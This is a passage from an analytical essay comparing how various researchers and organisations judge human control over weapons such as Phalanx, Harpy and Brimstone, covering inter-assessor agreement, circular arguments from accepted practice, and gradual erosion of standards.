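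| Bode and Watts | | Air defences as a group: not enough in some situations | | Loitering munitions as a group, including Lancet: perhaps more nominal than meaningful |
| British forces in Afghanistan | | | Not enough for that campaign | |
| Dickow and colleagues | | | | |
| Scharre and Horowitz | | | | |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen | | | | |
| Marsh | | | | |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | | | | |
| ICRC | | | | |

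Of the 40 cells, 33 are empty. In about a third of those, the assessor classed, scored or described the weapon without giving a verdict. The assessor may have given one elsewhere, so an empty cell means only that no verdict is known.

Some of the entries were borderline. Dickow and colleagues gave Harpy and Phalanx 9 out of 10 for the absence of human control, but that score measures how much control is missing, not whether the remaining control is enough. British forces are included because their rules of engagement in Afghanistan ruled out the original Brimstone. Bode and Watts judged groups of weapons, and their finding on loitering munitions doesn't cover Harpy. Without the two group verdicts, only five cells would be filled, three of them by Amoroso and Tamburrini.

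### Why there is no rate of agreement

No two of these assessors independently applied the same criteria to the same weapon, so their rate of agreement can't be calculated.

Of the assessors, Amoroso and Tamburrini use the method closest to that of Bode and Watts. Both pairs adapted Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control, and both put a gun like Phalanx, in automatic mode, at the level where a person can only veto. But the scale describes what the person and the weapon each do, and doesn't set how much control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini add a rule that a veto may be enough for weapons that only defend against objects such as missiles. Bode and Watts add conditions about what the operator understands and can check. As a result, Amoroso and Tamburrini cautiously approve the gun, while Bode and Watts include it in a group of weapons that they judge unfavourably as a whole.

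The two assessors who judge Phalanx favourably rely on much the same reasons, and none of the three watched a crew at work, so the Phalanx column also should not be read as a vote of two to one.

A proper comparison would give several teams the same file on a weapon, its mode, its surroundings and what the crew knew. Each team would apply the same criteria without seeing the others' answers. The result would also need correcting for chance. If two teams each passed 80 per cent of cases at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of them:

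0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa for this correction:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If the teams agreed on 84 per cent of cases, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. Nobody appears to have run such a study on weapons in service.

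### Where the disagreements come from

Some assessors start from different factual claims. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, writes that the UN panel on Libya reported an autonomous attack with Kargu-2 in March 2020, but the panel's own wording makes a weaker claim. Bode uses the case mainly to show how uncertain the operator's role is, so her wider argument doesn't depend on it.

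People who judged Brimstone were judging different things. Marsh classed the missile by what it can do without help, while British commanders decided which uses of it to allow in a particular campaign. Both can be right, and most of this disagreement disappears once everyone states which mode of the missile they are judging.

Assessors can agree on how a weapon works and still disagree about whether it "selects" its target. Scharre and Horowitz discuss the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found a ship and fired at it, so Scharre and Horowitz say the crew selected the target. They object to writers who say that a homing weapon selects its target because it has a seeker, since by that definition autonomous weapons would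 have existed since about the time of the Wren.

They reach the opposite answer for an encapsulated torpedo mine, which waits in the water and releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. The torpedo could home in the same way as the Wren, but nobody has chosen the ship it attacks. A Brimstone sent to search an area falls between these two cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the crew selects the targets when it fires a salvo at a line of tanks it has identified, but not when the missile searches a box where the crew only expects to find tanks. Someone who thinks "the tanks in that box" is specific enough will disagree, even if both sides know exactly how the seeker works.

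Assessors disagree about Phalanx mainly because they give different weight to the type of target and the setting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots relied largely on both, while Bode and Watts put the operator's decision first. Yet both support regulation, and Bode and Watts endorse the campaign's call for a treaty. They disagree partly because the campaign's treaty proposal and the SIPRI–ICRC report each list several kinds of control without ranking them. Two people can accept everything on either list and still disagree about a gun that does well on its surroundings and badly on supervision.

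Two assessors could give Harpy the same marks and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, if one adds up a total and the other sets a condition. In MARA, the risk score by Dickow and colleagues, Harpy's near-maximum mark for lack of control was one of fourteen, and good marks elsewhere kept its total below the threshold for closer scrutiny. Amoroso and Tamburrini require that a person be able to approve or veto the machine's choice of target, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that one can still trace that choice to a person. A Harpy that searches for hours doesn't meet that exception, and a small warhead or a short range wouldn't compensate for it.

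### Should accepted weapons set the standard?

Scharre and Horowitz think that people sometimes argue about future weapons from an idealised picture of human control that ignores how armed forces already fight. In air combat beyond visual range, for example, the pilot can't see the other aircraft, even as a picture on a screen, and has to judge from radar data, altitude, speed and identification signals whether it is hostile. Some missiles have no data on a particular aircraft at launch, so the pilot has to ensure that only the intended aircraft will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. A rule that attackers must see their targets would prohibit this ordinary practice.

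They argue more generally that if a rule covers weapons that armed forces have used widely for decades without significant concerns, it almost certainly fails to identify what is new about autonomy. They also think automation has increased human control in one important respect, because guided weapons let an attacker hit one building, or even one floor, whereas earlier air forces bombed whole cities.

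Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operator of a supervised defence such as Goalkeeper may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement. But the operator can stop the next one, and because the crew is on the same ship or base as the weapon, someone can disable the hardware if the software fails or a hacker interferes. A measure based on response time leaves out this form of control.

The paper is mainly about definitions and doesn't examine the moral and legal questions in detail. It supports the view that anyone who rejects Phalanx needs a good reason, but it doesn't establish that a Phalanx crew has enough control.

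Bode and Watts see the same history as the problem. They think the operator's small role in air defence has become a norm, by which they mean an understanding, perhaps unwritten, of what is appropriate.

Bode and Watts start with the Second World War. Naval gunners tracked aircraft by hand, even when the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of the aircraft to aim. During the Battle of Britain, staff at headquarters filtered radar reports before passing them to fighter squadrons. Faster aircraft and missiles later left less time to decide, and designers gave more of the work to machines. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states now have about 2,000 close-in systems on ships. If Bode and Watts are right about how norms form, each navy that adopts such a gun makes the operator's small role look more normal.

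Bode extends the argument to loitering munitions and to AI decision support systems, which help military staff by finding patterns in data or suggesting what to do. She says many loitering munitions seem to have a latent capability to attack without a person's assessment, and she expects that armies with this capability may eventually use it. The anti-personnel models in her sample can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. In her view, governments lowered the standard gradually and unintentionally, through many separate decisions about design and use.

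The two sides are partly measuring different things. Scharre and Horowitz look at control over the effect, while Bode and Watts look at control over the decision. Control over effects could have risen while control over decisions fell. A bomber crew in 1943 might have had hours to think about its target and then missed it by a kilometre, whereas a modern gun may hit the right missile before its operator has had time to think.

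### Are the two arguments circular?

The argument from accepted weapons is circular if the only reason to think that a weapon is under enough control is that armed forces have accepted it. Let A be the set of accepted weapons and P(S) the set of weapons that a proposed standard S would pass. Suppose somebody rejects every standard unless

A ⊆ P(S)

Phalanx will then meet every standard that remains, because it is in A. We can't learn anything about the gun from this result, since the way of choosing standards guaranteed it.

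Scharre and Horowitz can reply that they rely on experience as well as acceptance. They write of weapons that have caused no significant concerns, and they object to rules that would ban weapons without clear evidence of harm. If a weapon has served for decades and harmed few people it shouldn't have, that is some evidence that its users control it well enough. A bad record could also count against a weapon, so the argument isn't circular.

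Landmines are a good test of this reply. Armies had long used anti-personnel mines when the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited them for the states that joined it. Long use therefore doesn't prove that a weapon is acceptable, but an argument from experience is still consistent with the ban, because the mines had done a great deal of visible harm. Scharre and Horowitz leave ordinary mines out of their comparison, arguing that they are simple, predictable and stay in a known place. As a result, they don't test their argument on the best-known example of a familiar weapon that many states came to reject.

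Experience also supports some of their examples less well than others. They list Aegis and Patriot among the supervised defences that many countries use, but an Aegis crew has shot down an airliner and Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts rely on history, which can show that operators now do less than they did in 1940, but not that they do too little. To argue that practice has lowered the standard for human control, they need a standard that doesn't come from practice. Earlier practice can't provide that standard, because a gunner who aimed by hand may also have had too little control.

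They do propose an outside standard, namely their three conditions on what an operator must understand and be able to scrutinise, and they want international law to make these hard limits. But they support the conditions partly with evidence from accidents, so the argument risks being circular. If a researcher studies five failures, finds that the operators lacked understanding and makes understanding a condition, those five cases will fail it automatically and can't count as fresh evidence for it. A fair test would apply the conditions to other engagements, including uneventful ones, and check whether crews that met them made fewer mistakes. No such test seems to have been published.

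The law also gives the conditions some support. As Article 36 argues, a commander who doesn't know that civilian vehicles also match the target profile can't properly weigh the expected harm to civilians, which the law requires. That is a reason to require understanding of the weapon and the setting, whatever armed forces usually do. It is a weaker reason to require an operator to scrutinise each of the machine's choices at the moment of firing, because a commander could weigh that harm before switching the weapon on.

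Bode wants policymakers to set the standard for human control through explicit ethical choices instead of letting it build up from practice. This avoids judging practice by a standard derived from that same practice, but a government that makes a different ethical choice can then deny that control is too low.

Her first recommendation could narrow the disagreement. She asks states to specify what the people who exercise control are there to do, and lists goals that others have suggested, including keeping somebody accountable, correcting the machine, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. For Phalanx, these goals lead to different verdicts:

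- The operator is a poor fail-safe when there are only a few seconds to act.
- The captain who ordered automatic mode can still be accountable for that decision.
- Dignity is hardly at stake when the target is a missile with nobody aboard.
- Slowing the decision down would defeat the purpose of the gun.

Two assessors could both be right about how the gun works and still disagree about its use at sea. One who cares most about accountability could approve of it, while one who expects the operator to catch mistakes could not.

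Scharre and Horowitz also need a standard that doesn't come from state practice, though this is less obvious. Israel had sold Harpy to four countries by the time they wrote, but they treat it as a rare exception rather than part of the benchmark because it searches a wide area for a target that nobody has chosen. That is a good reason, but it isn't based on what states accept. They have judged which existing weapons should count as examples of normal human control, and they can't justify that judgement by appealing to existing weapons.

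### Can criteria pass every existing weapon and still exclude anything?

Criteria that permit every weapon in service can still exclude weapons that nobody has built. Germany proposed a definition covering only systems that assess a changing situation without predefined goals and work out for themselves how to respond. Article 36 takes this to mean roughly that the weapon would create its own target profiles. A ban on such weapons would allow Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone but forbid something engineers might try to build. Article 36 considers the definition too narrow as a starting point for the whole debate, but would include such a ban among its rules.

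Its other proposals would affect some existing weapons. They would prohibit systems whose target profiles users can't effectively understand and systems that target people, such as a drone that searches for infantry or a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who approaches. Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone could probably stay in service, with limits on how long and over what area they operate. Most weapons in service would pass, so the rules don't require an impossible level of control, but they would still change what some armies do.

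Article 36 also suggests banning the use of a weapon where civilian objects that fit its target profile are mixed with military objects that fit it too. It notes that systems some states already have may pose this risk, and that those states haven't explained how they interpret the law on this point. One example would be a Phalanx set to fire at small boats in a strait full of fishing boats.

Much of the dispute depends on what it means for a weapon to "pass". This can mean that the weapon has at least one acceptable use, or that all its usual uses are acceptable. Even if every weapon in service had at least one acceptable use, the criteria could still rule out using Harpy over a populated region or leaving a Phalanx on automatic for days near an airport. Scharre and Horowitz have a strong case against any standard under which no use of Phalanx could pass, and this is compatible with Bode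 and Watts's strong case against treating one acceptable use as approval for all the others.

Even criteria that exclude something today may exclude less each year if they compare each new weapon with the last one. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to decide, and a government accepts any upgrade that leaves at least 90 per cent of the time allowed by the version before. If every upgrade uses the whole allowance, the time after ten of them is:

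60 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 21 seconds

After twenty upgrades, the time has fallen from 60 seconds to about 7. No upgrade has failed, although a government asked to make that cut in one step might well have refused. The figures are invented, but Bode and Watts worry about this kind of gradual change.

A defender of existing weapons could stop the drift by comparing every upgrade with the weapons of a fixed year, but the choice of year would have no obvious basis, and everything already in service by then would escape scrutiny. A minimum number of seconds wouldn't work well either, because a navy facing faster missiles might have to choose between breaking the rule and losing a ship.

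It would be better to specify what people must ensure, for example that the gun doesn't fire at a friendly aircraft. If the operator no longer has time to prevent that, the navy would have to show what else prevents it, such as a controlled flight path or an exclusion zone. Part of the safeguard might be technical. Article 36 describes a possible missile defence system for ships that automatically stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It thinks this could be manageable in a ship's controlled surroundings, provided the navy doesn't use the feature as a reason to run the system continuously or supervise it less.
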